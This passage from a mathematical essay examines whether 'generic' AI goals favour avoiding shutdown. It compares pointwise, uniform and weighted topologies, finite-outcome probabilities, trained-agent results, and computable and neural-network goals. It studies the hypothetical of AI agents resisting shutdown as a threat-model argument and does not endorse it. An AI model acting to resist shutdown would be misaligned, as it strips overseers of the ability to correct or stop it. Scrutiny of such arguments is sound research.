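Measuring every one of an AI's utilities to within 0.001 could confirm that its goal has a clear winner with a large margin, but not that its goal has no best outcome. Gaumont and colleagues use a lemma that, in its simplest case, turns a near-best outcome into a best one by a small uniform change. For numbered outcomes, we can do this by capping the goal. If we lower every value of the climbing goal above 0.999 to 0.999, outcome 999 becomes a best outcome, tied with all later ones, and no value moves by more than 0.001. Ioffe and Lucchetti remark that in applications people usually know the function they are optimising only up to some error, so a small change to it matters little. Measuring only finitely many utilities could confirm neither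 kind of goal, however small the error.

### Ranking shutdown first

Let outcome 0 be shutdown. A goal *favours shutdown* if u(0) ≥ u(j) for every outcome *j*.

Under the pointwise topology, the goals that favour shutdown are nowhere dense. They form a closed set because each condition u(0) ≥ u(j) involves only two outcomes and is preserved under pointwise limits. They contain no nonempty open set because any basic neighbourhood of such a goal restricts the values of only finitely many outcomes. We can choose an outcome *j* outside that finite set, set its value to 1, and lower the value of shutdown slightly if it was 1. The resulting goal is still in the neighbourhood but prefers *j* to shutdown.

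Under the uniform topology, neither favouring shutdown nor its opposite is negligible. The earlier three-outcome example, which gives shutdown 0.9 and everything else 0.1, or the reverse, works however many outcomes there are.

So in the pointwise topology, a generic goal ranks something above shutdown, which looks like step 1 of the argument to be tested. But the proof does not depend on outcome 0 being shutdown. If outcome 7 is the one where the AI rules the world, a generic goal ranks something above that too. Turner and colleagues show something similar in the finite case, where agents that maximise long-run average reward tend not to end up staying in any *given* single state. This applies to the "game over" state in Pac-Man, and equally to a robot standing idle forever at one particular spot in a room.

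We can also recover the earlier result this way. A goal has a best outcome if it ranks outcome 0 first, or outcome 1, or outcome 2, and so on. Each of these cases defines a set of goals that is nowhere dense under the pointwise topology, so their union is meager. Under the uniform topology, each set contains an open ball, and the union is residual.

Ranking some outcome above shutdown leads an agent to resist shutdown only if it can bring that outcome about. Suppose the agent can reach only outcomes 0 to 9. Whether shutdown is its best available option then depends only on the utilities of those ten outcomes. The set of goals for which shutdown is best contains a nonempty pointwise open set, and so does the set for which it isn't. The pointwise result therefore holds only if the agent can reach infinitely many outcomes.

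The dependence on topology also disappears if shutdown only has to be within 0.01 of the best outcome. Utilities never exceed 1, so this holds for every goal that gives shutdown more than 0.99. These goals form a pointwise open set, so the property is not negligible under either topology. Its negation isn't negligible either, since it holds for every goal that gives shutdown less than 0.1 and outcome 1 more than 0.9.

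### The same question with finitely many outcomes

Suppose the utilities of *n* outcomes are drawn independently from a single continuous distribution. Ties have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to have the highest utility. The probability that shutdown is the best outcome is therefore 1/*n*, which is 10% for ten outcomes and one in a million for a million outcomes.

As *n* grows, these probabilities approach the pointwise result. But for any fixed *n* of at least 2, the set of utility functions that favour shutdown is neither meager nor residual. The topological classification is therefore the same for ten outcomes as for a million, even though the difference between the two is what someone worried about shutdown would care about.

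Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, reach nearly the same fraction for a trained agent. They assume that the agent ends up with a reward function drawn at random from those for which its behaviour in training was optimal. In a new situation, the agent can then shut down or carry on. Shutting down yields the reward of the shutdown state once. If the agent carries on, it can reach any of *n* other states and keep returning to it, often enough that the discounted visits add up to more than one.

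If a reward function makes shutdown optimal here, shutdown must have a higher reward than each of those *n* states. Swapping its reward with that of any one of them makes shutdown suboptimal. The agent saw none of these states in training, so the swapped function fits the training data just as well. The *n* possible swaps all give different reward functions, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. This lower bound is 90% for nine alternatives and 99.9999% for 999,999.

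Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this, including that there are finitely many states and that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The assumption of a random draw plays the same role as independence in the 1/n calculation, and like the equal counting of shufflings, it doesn't account for any effort to train an AI to accept shutdown. Their set of compatible goals also resembles a pointwise neighbourhood, because training restricts the goal only in the states the agent visited.

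*n* depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose the 999,999 alternatives to shutdown fall into nine groups, and the agent cares only about which group the outcome falls in. If the nine group utilities and the utility of shutdown are independent draws, the probability that shutdown has the highest utility is 1/10 again. Thorstad's network of harmless states also relies on this freedom to choose how outcomes are divided.

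Tolerance makes a large difference here too. Let the draws be uniform between 0 and 1, and ask for the probability that shutdown is within ε of the best outcome. If shutdown has utility x, this happens with probability (x + ε)ⁿ⁻¹ when x is below 1 − ε, and with certainty otherwise. Averaging over x gives

ε + (1 − εⁿ)/n.

For ε = 0.01 and ten outcomes, the probability is 11%, slightly more than the 10% probability that shutdown is exactly the best. For a million outcomes, it is about 1%, ten thousand times the probability that shutdown is exactly the best. With many outcomes, most of the goals that rate shutdown very highly rank another outcome slightly higher.

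### A feature on which the two topologies agree

Some features have the same status in both the pointwise and uniform topologies. One is having values that settle to a limit, so that all sufficiently high-numbered outcomes have nearly the same utility. The agent in the earlier project example, which discounts the future by 1% a year, has a goal with this feature, because 0.99ⁱ · v(i) shrinks to zero when v is bounded.

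Under the uniform topology, these goals form a nowhere dense set. The set is closed because if u is within ε of a goal that settles, u's values eventually differ from each other by less than 3ε. If this holds for every ε > 0, u settles too. The set contains no non-empty open set because any goal in it can be moved a fraction ε of the way towards the goal that alternates between 0 and 1. This changes no value by more than ε, but the new goal does not settle, since its values eventually alternate between being close to one number and being close to another that is ε away.

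Under the pointwise topology, the goals that settle form a meager set. If a goal settles, there is some *N* after which no two of its values differ by more than 1/2. For each *N*, the goals with this property form a closed set. This set contains no nonempty open set, because a basic neighbourhood restricts only finitely many outcomes, and we can give two unrestricted outcomes after *N* the values 0 and 1. Since there are countably many choices of *N*, the goals that settle lie in a countable union of nowhere dense sets.

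Whether a goal settles doesn't depend on any finite number of its values. Features like this are called tail properties. *The Baire Category of Subsequences and Permutations which preserve Limit Points* (2020) cites a general law that, under the pointwise topology, the set of goals with a given tail property is either meager or residual if it differs from some open set by only a meager set. The law doesn't hold for the uniform topology. For example, "all values from some point on are below 1/2" is a tail property that is meager under the pointwise topology. Under the uniform topology it is neither meager nor residual, because it holds throughout the ball of radius 0.1 around the goal that gives 1/4 everywhere and fails throughout the ball of the same radius around the goal that gives 3/4 everywhere.

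With probability 1, independent uniform draws also fail to settle, but the share of the first *N* outcomes with utility above 0.9 tends to 10% as *N* grows. Goldstern, Schmeling and Winkler (2007), in *Further Baire results on the distribution of subsequences*, describe how the distribution of the first *N* values of a generic sequence comes arbitrarily close to every probability distribution again and again as *N* grows. For a pointwise-generic goal, the share above 0.9 therefore swings forever between nearly 0% and nearly 100%. The set of goals for which the share tends to 10% has probability 1 under the draws but is meager in the pointwise topology.

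The agreement disappears when the weights grow without limit. Two goals at a finite weighted distance differ by less and less at higher outcomes, so if one settles, the other does too. Every ball of radius 1 therefore contains only goals that settle or only goals that don't.

The table classifies each feature as meager, residual, or neither. The last column gives the probability of the feature when the utilities of all the numbered outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

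| Feature of a goal | Pointwise | Uniform | Growing weights | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a best outcome | meager | residual | neither | 0 |
| Some single option is within 0.01 of the supremum | every goal | every goal | every goal | 1 |
| Ranks shutdown at least as high as everything else | nowhere dense | neither | neither | 0 |
| Rates shutdown within 0.01 of everything else | neither | neither | neither | 0.01 |
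| Values settle to a limit | meager | nowhere dense | neither | 0 |

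## Why the verdict changes, and how far it can be changed

To prove that a property is generic, we usually find countably many open dense sets such that any utility function in all of them has the property. Making the topology finer adds open sets. Sets that were already open stay open, but a dense set must meet every non-empty open set, so it may stop being dense when there are more of them. If we make the topology coarser instead, dense sets stay dense but open sets may stop being open.

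A proof of genericity can therefore fail when it is moved from the pointwise topology to the uniform one, or the reverse. Properties of best outcomes give an example of each. The set of goals with some value above 0.99 is open in both topologies but dense only in the pointwise one. The set of goals with a clear winner is dense in both but open only in the uniform one.

In the discrete topology, as we saw, a property is generic only if every goal has it. The same is true at the opposite extreme, where only the empty set and the whole space are open, because every non-empty set is then dense and only the empty set is meager. Refining a topology thus doesn't steadily increase or decrease the number of generic properties. Generic properties that some goals lack appear only between these extremes, and which ones appear depends on which topology we choose.

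### Reversals in optimisation and geometry

Mathematicians have found the same effect with objects other than goals. Beer and Lucchetti (1991), in *Convex optimization and the epi-distance topology*, study convex functions to be minimised. Well-posedness means the same as it did for goals, with a unique minimiser in place of a unique best outcome. For example, let the points be infinite lists of numbers (x₀, x₁, x₂, …) whose squares have a finite sum, with the usual distance.

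The *epi-distance topology* treats each function as the region on and above its graph. Two functions are close if every point in some large ball is nearly the same distance from both regions. Beer and Lucchetti prove that most convex functions are well-posed under this topology.

The *Mosco topology* is coarser. For functions fₙ to converge to f in it, each point p must be the limit of points pₙ with fₙ(pₙ) approaching f(p). Also, whenever points pₙ stay within a bounded region and approach p, even if only coordinate by coordinate, the values fₙ(pₙ) must not end up below f(p). Beer and Lucchetti show that well-posedness stops being generic under this topology whenever the space of points is infinite-dimensional. Ioffe and Lucchetti report that a generic function is then unbounded below, so it has no minimum.

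A small example shows how this happens. Let

f(x) = x₀² + x₁² + x₂² + …,

which is well-posed, with its minimum at the zero list. Let fₙ be the same function with the term xₙ² replaced by xₙ/n. Each fₙ is unbounded below, because we can make xₙ as negative as we like. The fₙ nevertheless converge to f in the Mosco topology. At any fixed point, xₙ² and xₙ/n both shrink to zero as *n* grows. Along a bounded sequence of points that converges coordinate by coordinate, the term xₙ/n still shrinks to zero, and the remaining squares eventually include any finite collection of coordinates we care to name, so the costs can't end up too low.

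In the epi-distance topology the fₙ don't converge to f. The list with 1 in place *n* and 0 elsewhere has value 1 under f and only 1/n under fₙ, and all these lists lie in one ball. The same thing happened with the goals eᵢ, where a large disagreement moved to higher and higher outcomes and the pointwise topology didn't detect it.

For each *k*, the functions that fall below −k somewhere form an open set in both topologies, but this set is dense only in the Mosco topology. In the epi-distance topology, a convex function close to f is still clearly higher all around the unit sphere than near the centre. Convexity then forces it to keep rising further out, so it can't be unbounded below.

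*On Mosco convergence of convex sets* (Beer, 1988) gives an example of a property that is generic under the Mosco topology but not under a finer one. Beer calls a closed convex set almost Chebyshev if the points that have a unique nearest point in the set form a dense set that is also a countable intersection of open sets. He proves that, under the Mosco topology, a generic closed convex set is almost Chebyshev in any separable reflexive space, including every finite-dimensional space.

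The finer topology comes from the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far either set extends beyond the other. The counterexample Beer cites uses a half-space and the box norm. In the plane, the distance between two points under this norm is the larger of their horizontal and vertical gaps. Let H be all points on or below the horizontal axis. The point (0, 1) is at distance 1 from every point (s, 0) with s between −1 and 1, so it has a segment of nearest points in H, as does every other point above the axis.

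Tilting the edge of H slightly makes the nearest point unique, because a square ball then touches the edge at a corner. But however small the tilt, the gap between the old and new edges grows without limit away from the origin, so the tilted set is infinitely far from H in the Hausdorff distance. The only closed convex sets at a finite Hausdorff distance from H are half-planes with a horizontal edge, and they all have the same defect as H. In the Mosco topology, which for sets in the plane depends only on closeness on bounded regions, a slight tilt is a small change.

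Two incompatible properties can each be generic under different topologies. *On typical properties of Hilbert space operators* (Eisner and Mátrai, 2010) gives an example using contractions, the linear rules that turn one infinite list of this kind into another without increasing its length. In the weak topology, two contractions are close if, for finitely many inputs, finitely many coordinates of the outputs nearly agree. A generic contraction is then unitary, meaning that it preserves every length and is reversible. In the strong topology, the whole outputs must nearly agree, still for finitely many inputs. A generic contraction is then, up to a change of coordinates, a backward shift, which deletes the first of infinitely many blocks of numbers and moves the others up. A backward shift is not unitary, because it sends some non-zero lists to zero.

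In the norm topology, where outputs must agree uniformly over all inputs of length 1, Eisner and Mátrai find no generic properties of comparable interest. They attribute this to the topology being so fine that many different properties can each hold on a non-meager set. The same thing happened with goals when the weights grew without limit, and every feature that didn't hold for all goals came out as "neither".

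### When different topologies agree

Different topologies sometimes agree on what is generic. In *Generic properties of ℓ_p-contractions and similar operator topologies*, Grivaux, Matheron and Menet (2022) study contractions when length is measured with exponents other than 2. For real numbers and exponent 3, the weak topology, the strong topology, and every topology between the weak one and a still finer one have exactly the same residual sets. The reversal that Eisner and Mátrai describe therefore depends on the exponent 2. Grivaux and colleagues could prove full agreement only for the exponents 3 and 3/2, and they make no conjecture for complex numbers.

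Their method gives a test for whether two topologies, one finer than the other, have the same dense sets. They do if the goals at which closeness in the coarse topology implies closeness in the fine one are dense in the fine topology. To see why, let D be a dense set in the coarse topology and U a non-empty open set in the fine one. U contains one of these goals, and some coarse neighbourhood of that goal lies inside U. D meets this neighbourhood, so it meets U. Any two topologies with the same dense sets also have the same nowhere dense sets, and so the same meager and residual sets.

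When utilities can take any value between 0 and 1, the pointwise and uniform topologies fail this test as badly as possible, because there are no special goals. Every pointwise neighbourhood of a goal contains goals that differ from that goal by at least 1/2 at some outcome the neighbourhood does not restrict.

The pointwise and uniform topologies agree on which properties are generic if we admit only goals whose utilities add up to at most 1. Take a goal u with a total of exactly 1, and a finite list of outcomes that accounts for nearly all of it. If another goal in the set nearly matches u on the list, its utilities there also add up to nearly 1. Both goals therefore assign very little utility to any outcome off the list, so they are uniformly close. The goals with a total of exactly 1 are also dense in the uniform topology, since we can spread a shortfall of s over *k* outcomes and change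 no value by more than s/k. The two topologies still differ on this set, because the eᵢ belong to it and converge to the all-zero goal only pointwise.

Grivaux and colleagues prove a similar result for weighted distances on the unit ball of ℓ_p, which consists of the lists of numbers whose absolute values, raised to the power *p*, add up to at most 1. Any two bounded sequences of positive weights that come arbitrarily close to zero give the same residual sets, even when neither of the resulting topologies is finer than the other.

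### Choosing a topology to fit the conclusion

If nothing restricts the choice of topology, we can make almost any set of goals generic. It is enough that the set and its complement each have as many members as there are real numbers. The goals that rank shutdown first meet this condition. We can give shutdown the value 1 and choose the other values freely. For goals outside the set, we can give outcome 1 the value 1 and shutdown the value 0, and the remaining values are again free.

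Let K be the set of numbers between 0 and 1 whose decimal digits are all 3s and 7s. K has as many members as the real line, and so does its complement. K is also nowhere dense, because any interval that overlaps the range from 0 to 1 contains all the numbers that start with some particular string of digits followed by a 5, and none of those is in K. Now give every goal u its own real number φ(u) as a label, using up all the real numbers, so that goals in S get the labels outside K and all other goals get the labels in K. Define the distance between two goals as

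d(u, v) = |φ(u) − φ(v)|.

This is the real line with its points renamed. It is complete and separable (some countable set is dense in it), and S is residual in it. If we swap the labels, so that goals in S get the labels in K, we get another complete separable metric, in which S is meager.

So it is true but useless to say that generic goals resist shutdown under some well-behaved topology, since they rank shutdown first under another that is equally well-behaved. Completeness and separability make category arguments work, but they don't constrain which goals are generic. Using step 1 therefore requires a topology that is related to utilities.

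### What continuity of the utilities rules out

The weakest such requirement is that the utility of each outcome varies continuously with the goal, so that a small enough change of goal makes only a small change to u(0), to u(1), and so on. A topology meets this requirement exactly when it is at least as fine as the pointwise topology. The pointwise, uniform and growing-weight topologies all meet it.

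If we also require the space to be Baire, some verdicts become impossible. A non-empty pointwise open set stays open in any finer topology, and a non-empty open set in a Baire space is not meager. The goals that rate outcome 1 above shutdown form a non-empty pointwise open set. So no topology that meets both requirements makes it generic to rank shutdown first, and the relabelled metric that did so must violate the continuity requirement.

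The same reasoning limits which features can go from negligible to generic. Suppose a feature is meager in the pointwise topology and residual in some finer topology that makes the space a Baire space. Then neither the goals with the feature nor the goals without it can contain a non-empty pointwise open set. This means that no finite number of measurements of utilities, each with some margin of error, could confirm that a goal has the feature or that it lacks it. Having a best outcome meets this condition, but preferring resources to shutdown by a margin of 0.1 does not, so no change of topology within these limits can turn that preference from negligible into generic or the other way round.

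Less drastic changes are easy to make. For example, we can start with the pointwise topology and declare the set of goals that rank shutdown first to be open as well. Every utility still varies continuously. The space is still a Baire space, because it now consists of two separate pieces, one closed in the original space and one open in it, and each piece is a Baire space. The set was nowhere dense in the original topology, but in the new one it is neither meager nor residual. We can do this to any non-empty closed set of goals other than the whole space, so requiring utilities to vary continuously is never enough to keep such a set negligible.

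### Linear spaces leave no choice

A much stronger restriction applies when the goals form a *linear space*, meaning that sums and multiples of goals in the space are also in it. A *vector topology* is one in which adding and scaling goals are continuous. A linear space of goals has at most one vector topology that comes from a complete metric and makes every utility vary continuously. In analysis, this is a basic fact about FK spaces, which are linear spaces of sequences with a topology of this kind that is also locally convex.

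We can prove this for topologies that come from norms, using the Baire category theorem. Let N₁ and N₂ be two complete norms on the same linear space, each making every utility continuous, and let N = N₁ + N₂.

N is also complete. If the members of a sequence get arbitrarily close to each other under N, they do so under both N₁ and N₂, so the sequence converges to some u under N₁ and some v under N₂. At each outcome *i*, u(i) and v(i) are limits of the same numbers, so u = v, and the sequence converges to u under N.

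Let B be the set of goals with N(x) ≤ 1. Every goal lies in one of the sets B, 2B, 3B and so on. The space is a Baire space under N₁, so these sets can't all be nowhere dense. They are scaled copies of each other, so B is not nowhere dense, and its closure under N₁ therefore contains a ball. B contains −x whenever it contains x, and it contains the average of any two of its members, so the closure contains a ball of some radius r around the zero goal.

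Take any x with N₁(x) < r. Some b₁ in B is so close to x that N₁(x − b₁) < r/2. Applying the same step at half the scale gives a b₂ with N(b₂) ≤ 1/2 and N₁(x − b₁ − b₂) < r/4, and so on. The corrections have N-sizes of at most 1, 1/2, 1/4, …, so they add up, under N, to a goal of size at most 2, and that goal is x. By scaling, we get

N₂(x) ≤ N(x) ≤ (2/r) · N₁(x) for every x.

Exchanging the two norms gives an inequality in the other direction, so both norms have the same open sets, as any two norms do on finite lists.

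The general case follows from the closed graph theorem. Let X and Y be spaces with complete metrisable vector topologies. The theorem says that a linear map from X to Y is continuous if, whenever a sequence xₙ converges to x and its images converge to y, the image of x is y. We apply this to the identity map on the space of goals, with one topology on each side. The condition holds because x and y have the same utility at every outcome.

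So the only candidate is the uniform topology on the space of all bounded goals, with no common bound, and the pointwise topology on the space of all real-valued goals. Reversing the verdict requires dropping one of the theorem's conditions, and there are several ways to do that.

One option is to use a set of goals that isn't a linear space. The goals with values between 0 and 1 don't form one, because two of them can sum to more than 1, which is why two complete topologies could give different verdicts there. The set of contractions isn't a linear space either. Grivaux and colleagues note that the space of all bounded operators is not a Baire space under any of the topologies they compare, while the contractions alone are much better behaved. Eisner and Mátrai chose contractions because these form a Baire space in all five topologies they study.

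We can also change the verdict by changing which goals we admit. The proof that a generic goal has a clear winner also works for all bounded goals under the uniform topology, since raising the value of a nearly best outcome by ε makes it a clear winner. But among all real-valued goals under the pointwise topology, a generic goal has no upper bound and so no best outcome. The verdicts differ even though each of these two linear spaces has only one suitable topology.

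Ioffe and Lucchetti give an example in which the set of allowed functions changes but the notion of closeness stays the same. They start with all continuous cost functions on a normed space with values of at least 0, and call two functions close if they nearly agree on a large ball. We can then lower a function to 0 at a distant point outside the ball, and the result is still close to the original. A generic function therefore takes values arbitrarily near its infimum arbitrarily far out, so it isn't well-posed. If we allow only functions that lie above some fixed function that grows to infinity, we can no longer do this, and a generic function is well-posed.

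A third way is to let some outcome's utility vary discontinuously. On a linear space, addition and scaling must remain continuous, so we can't just rename points arbitrarily. The axiom of choice provides a discontinuous linear map L from goals to numbers. We pick a non-zero goal z with L(z) = 0 and define the new distance between u and v as the old distance between u + L(u)·z and v + L(v)·z. This gives a complete vector topology that differs from the old one, so by the uniqueness theorem at least one outcome's utility is not continuous in the new topology. Such a topology seems unlikely to interest anyone who wants to predict an AI's goals.

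### Spaces in which every property is generic

The remaining condition is completeness. Without it, the space may not be a Baire space, and then "generic" can lose its meaning.

This happens to the bounded goals under the pointwise topology. For each whole number *k*, the goals whose values all lie between −*k* and *k* form a pointwise closed set. This set contains no non-empty open set, because a neighbourhood restricts only finitely many outcomes and we can give some other outcome the value *k* + 1. The set is therefore nowhere dense. Every bounded goal belongs to one of these sets, so the whole space is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. Every property of bounded goals, including resisting shutdown and welcoming it, is then both generic and negligible.

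Rescaling every bounded goal to fit between 0 and 1, as we have done so far, gives all the goals a common bound. Pointwise claims about generic goals, which are empty in the original space, then have content, even though both spaces describe the same possible preferences.

Requiring utility to be continuous in the outcome can cause the same failure. Suppose outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, … converge to another outcome x, as payments of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on of a dollar converge to nothing. Admit only continuous goals with values between 0 and 1, and use the pointwise topology. For each *n*, let Cₙ be the set of goals under which xₙ and every later outcome in the sequence have utilities within 1/3 of x's. By continuity, every goal belongs to some Cₙ. Each Cₙ is closed, and it contains no non-empty open set. This is because a neighbourhood restricts the utilities of only finitely many outcomes, so we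 can pick an unrestricted outcome beyond xₙ in the sequence. We can then move its utility to 0 or 1, whichever is further from x's, using a continuous spike narrow enough to miss x and the restricted outcomes. So the whole space is again meager.

Banakh, Mykhaylyuk and Zdomskyy (2010), in *On meager function spaces, network character and meager convergence in topological spaces*, prove a more general theorem that requires only a weaker kind of convergence. They also show that every infinite compact Hausdorff space contains a sequence that converges in this weaker sense. (In a Hausdorff space, any two distinct points lie in open sets that don't overlap.) The pointwise topology is therefore useless for claims about generic continuous goals on any such space of outcomes, including the numbered outcomes with a limiting outcome added. Without the limiting outcome, the same topology gave a Baire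 space and a definite verdict on best outcomes.

### Bounded and unbounded utility

Finally, let the space be all real-valued goals on the numbered outcomes, with the pointwise topology. The argument just given for bounded goals shows that they are meager here too. Unlike the space of bounded goals, this larger space has a complete metric, so it is not itself meager, and a generic goal is therefore unbounded. It is unbounded both above and below, since for each *k* the goals with some value above *k* form an open dense set, and so do the goals with some value below −*k*.

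Under the uniform topology, with distances above 1 counted as 1, the set of bounded goals is both open and closed, because any goal within 1/2 of a bounded goal at every outcome is bounded, and any goal within 1/2 of an unbounded one is unbounded. Neither kind is meager, which doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem because scaling is not continuous in this topology. If *u* is unbounded, then *u*/*n* is unbounded for every *n*, so dividing *u* by ever larger numbers never brings it close to the all-zero goal.

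The same pattern appears among closed convex sets. Beer found that in infinite-dimensional separable reflexive spaces, the bounded ones form a meager family under the Mosco topology. Under the Hausdorff distance, that family is both open and closed, because any set at a finite distance from a bounded set is bounded.

If a goal u is unbounded, some lotteries have infinite or undefined expected utility. When u has no upper bound, we can pick different outcomes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and give them probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each outcome contributes at least 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. If u has no lower bound either, a second lottery has an expected utility of minus infinity, and an even chance of the two lotteries has no expected utility at all. An expected-utility maximiser whose goal is pointwise-generic among all real-valued goals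 therefore can't rank every lottery, unless we allow only lotteries with finitely many outcomes or otherwise keep the expectations finite.

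## Which goals are in the space

A claim about "most" goals is relative to an *ambient space*, the set of all goals under consideration. Choosing this space includes deciding whether to allow unbounded goals, and that decision can determine whether such a claim is true before anyone picks a topology.

### Utilities over histories

Theorists who model very general agents often take an outcome to be an infinite history. At each step, the agent picks an action from a finite list and receives an observation from another finite list. Two histories are close if they agree for a long time, so a neighbourhood of a history consists of all the histories that match it for the first *n* steps.

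The set of histories is then compact. Because closeness here can be defined by a distance, this means that every sequence of histories has a subsequence that converges to a history. In any sequence, infinitely many terms share a first step, because only finitely many first steps exist. Infinitely many of those also share a second step, and so on. The shared steps form a history, and some subsequence converges to it.

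Every continuous utility therefore has a best history. If we take a sequence of histories whose utilities approach the supremum, some subsequence converges to a history h, and by continuity h attains the supremum. On the separate outcomes 0, 1, 2, ..., the set of utilities with a best outcome was residual under the uniform topology and meager under the pointwise one. Among continuous utilities on histories, having a best history is generic under every topology because every such utility has one.

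An agent controls only its actions, so it may not be able to bring about the best history. But if its utility function is continuous on a compact set of histories, it has an optimal policy, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for each finite history. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) treats two policies as close if they first disagree at a late step, and proves that the policies form a compact set. Two policies that agree through step *n* give the same probabilities to the first *n* steps of history, and the utility varies very little among histories that share a long enough beginning. Expected utility therefore varies continuously with the policy, so some policy maximises it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses a similar argument for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones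 more weight. The paper replaces AIXI's usual sum of rewards with any continuous utility.

They also give an example where continuity fails. At each step the agent can act or wait. If it first acts at step *t*, it receives 1 − 1/t and nothing afterwards, and if it never acts it receives 0. Acting first at step 100 gives 0.99, but waiting one more step always gives slightly more, so no policy is optimal, not even a randomised one.

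These are the values of the climbing goal, with outcome *i* meaning "first act at step *i* + 1". This example adds the history in which the agent never acts. A history that first acts at step *t* matches it for *t* − 1 steps, so these histories converge to it as *t* grows. Their utilities approach 1, but never acting has utility 0, so the utility function is discontinuous at that history and only there. If never acting had utility 1, the function would be continuous and never acting would be the best history.

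Discounting also restores continuity. Suppose the utility of a history is the sum of γₜ · rₜ, where the rewards rₜ lie between 0 and 1 and the positive weights γₜ have a finite total. Two histories that agree through step *n* differ in utility by at most γₙ₊₁ + γₙ₊₂ + …, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows. With γₜ = 0.99ᵗ, the largest possible utility is 99, and histories that agree for 1,000 steps differ by at most 0.0043. In the example, acting first at step *t* now has utility 0.99ᵗ · (1 − 1/t), which is highest at steps 10 and 11, tied at about 0.81.

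The lists of actions and observations have to be finite. If the agent could name any whole number *i* at the first step and receive utility i/(i + 1), its utility function would be continuous because it depends only on that step, but there would be no best history.

Continuity also excludes some goals that matter for AI risk. One is the goal that assigns 1 to every history in which the AI is never shut down and 0 to the rest. It is discontinuous because a shutdown can come arbitrarily late. Wyeth and Hutter concentrate on preferences about events at finite times, since there is often no optimal policy for events that depend on the whole infinite future. But this goal has many best histories, and someone who worries about AIs whose goal is to stay on forever may not accept a space that excludes it.

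Having a best history also doesn't mean that the agent is ever content. For example, if an agent gets a discounted reward of 1 for each step at which it acquires resources, its best history is one in which it acquires resources at every step.

### Goals a program can compute

We can restrict the goals further to those a machine could represent. A utility function is *computable* if some program, given an outcome and a precision, prints the outcome's utility to within that precision. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so we can list them all, which means that only countably many utility functions are computable.

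A point is *isolated* if it forms an open set by itself. If a space has no isolated points and every single point is closed, then each point is nowhere dense, so every countable set is meager. There are only countably many computable goals, so in a Baire space of this kind a generic goal is uncomputable. The pointwise, uniform and growing-weight topologies all meet these conditions. They have no isolated points because changing one utility slightly always gives a different goal nearby.

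Any rule that attributes at most one goal to each program attributes only countably many goals in total. This holds however a machine represents its goal, and it also holds if the rule infers the goal from the program's behaviour.

Every computable utility function on histories is continuous. A program that prints the utility of an infinite history to within 0.01 has to stop after reading finitely many steps, so all histories that share those steps have utilities within 0.02 of each other. Every computable utility function on histories therefore has a best history.

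Claims about generic goals are uninformative if the space contains only computable goals. That space is countable and has no isolated points, so every property in it is both generic and negligible, as in the rational numbers.

### Goals a neural network can have

A neural network with real-valued parameters can compute uncountably many functions, so counting isn't enough. The network passes its inputs through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds an adjustable constant (its bias), and applies a fixed activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The network's architecture is the number of neurons in each layer.

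Let X be an infinite compact set of outcomes. X could be a cube, or the set of histories, with each history coded as a decimal made of 3s and 7s so that histories that agree for a long time get nearby numbers. The ambient space is the set of all continuous goals on X with values between 0 and 1, under the uniform topology. This space is complete, so it is a Baire space. The following argument shows that the goals networks compute form a meager set in it.

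For a fixed architecture and whole number *k*, the parameter settings with no entry larger than *k* in absolute value form a closed and bounded set in finitely many dimensions, so this set is compact. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove that the function a network computes varies continuously with its parameters whenever the activation function is continuous. Continuous maps send compact sets to compact sets, so the functions computed with these settings also form a compact set. Those with values between 0 and 1 form a closed subset F, which is also compact.

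F contains no ball. Because X is infinite, it contains infinitely many open patches that don't overlap, and for each *n* there is a continuous goal gₙ that reaches 1 inside the nth patch and is 0 outside it. For any goal u and any ε between 0 and 1, the goals

(1 − ε) · u + ε · gₙ

all lie within ε of u, and any two of them are exactly ε apart. No subsequence of them converges, so a compact set can't contain them all. Since F is also closed, it is nowhere dense. There are countably many architectures and countably many values of *k*, so the goals of all networks together form a meager set.

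The proof assumes that the function depends continuously on the parameters. Without continuity, a machine with one parameter could represent any goal on the outcomes 0, 1, 2, ..., because a single exact real number can encode a complete list of their utilities. A physical computer stores each parameter to finite precision, so it can again represent only countably many goals.

This counts against step 2 of the argument to be tested, that an AI's goal will be generic unless something makes it special. Under the uniform topology on X, no neural network of any size has a generic goal. Running on a neural network is therefore enough to make a goal special, and a proof that generic goals favour avoiding shutdown might not apply to any AI that anyone could build.

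### What open dense sets can rescue

An advocate can reply that many proofs of genericity produce an open dense set, and such a set contains members of every dense family. Universal approximation theorems show that networks are such a family. Lindsey (2026), in *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Network Function Spaces*, recalls the classical result that ReLU networks with one hidden layer of arbitrary width can uniformly approximate every continuous function on a compact set of inputs.

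Similar results hold for machines that read an infinite sequence one step at a time. *Echo state networks are universal* (2018) proves that a class of recurrent networks can uniformly approximate any system with "fading memory" and bounded inputs. For finite alphabets, fading memory is the time-reversed version of the continuity condition we used for histories, so the distant past matters less and less instead of the distant future. The condition doesn't determine how fast past inputs lose their influence, just as continuity of a utility function doesn't determine a discount rate.

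The reply works for some properties. One, for goals on histories, is that the best history in which shutdown happens at the first step doesn't tie with the best one in which it doesn't. The goals with this property form an open set, which is also dense because shifting all the utilities on one side by a small amount breaks a tie. Network goals without a tie are therefore dense too, though we can't tell from this whether they favour shutdown.

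A residual set, however, only has to contain the intersection of countably many open dense sets, and it need not contain an open dense set itself. Each of those sets contains network goals, but their intersection may contain none. The set of goals that no network has is one such intersection. Having exactly one best history is a less artificial case. For each *n*, the goals whose best histories all share their first *n* steps form an open dense set, so for any finite number of these conditions, some network goals meet them all. A unique best history requires the condition to hold for every *n*. Some network goals do have a unique best history, but we have to check that separately.

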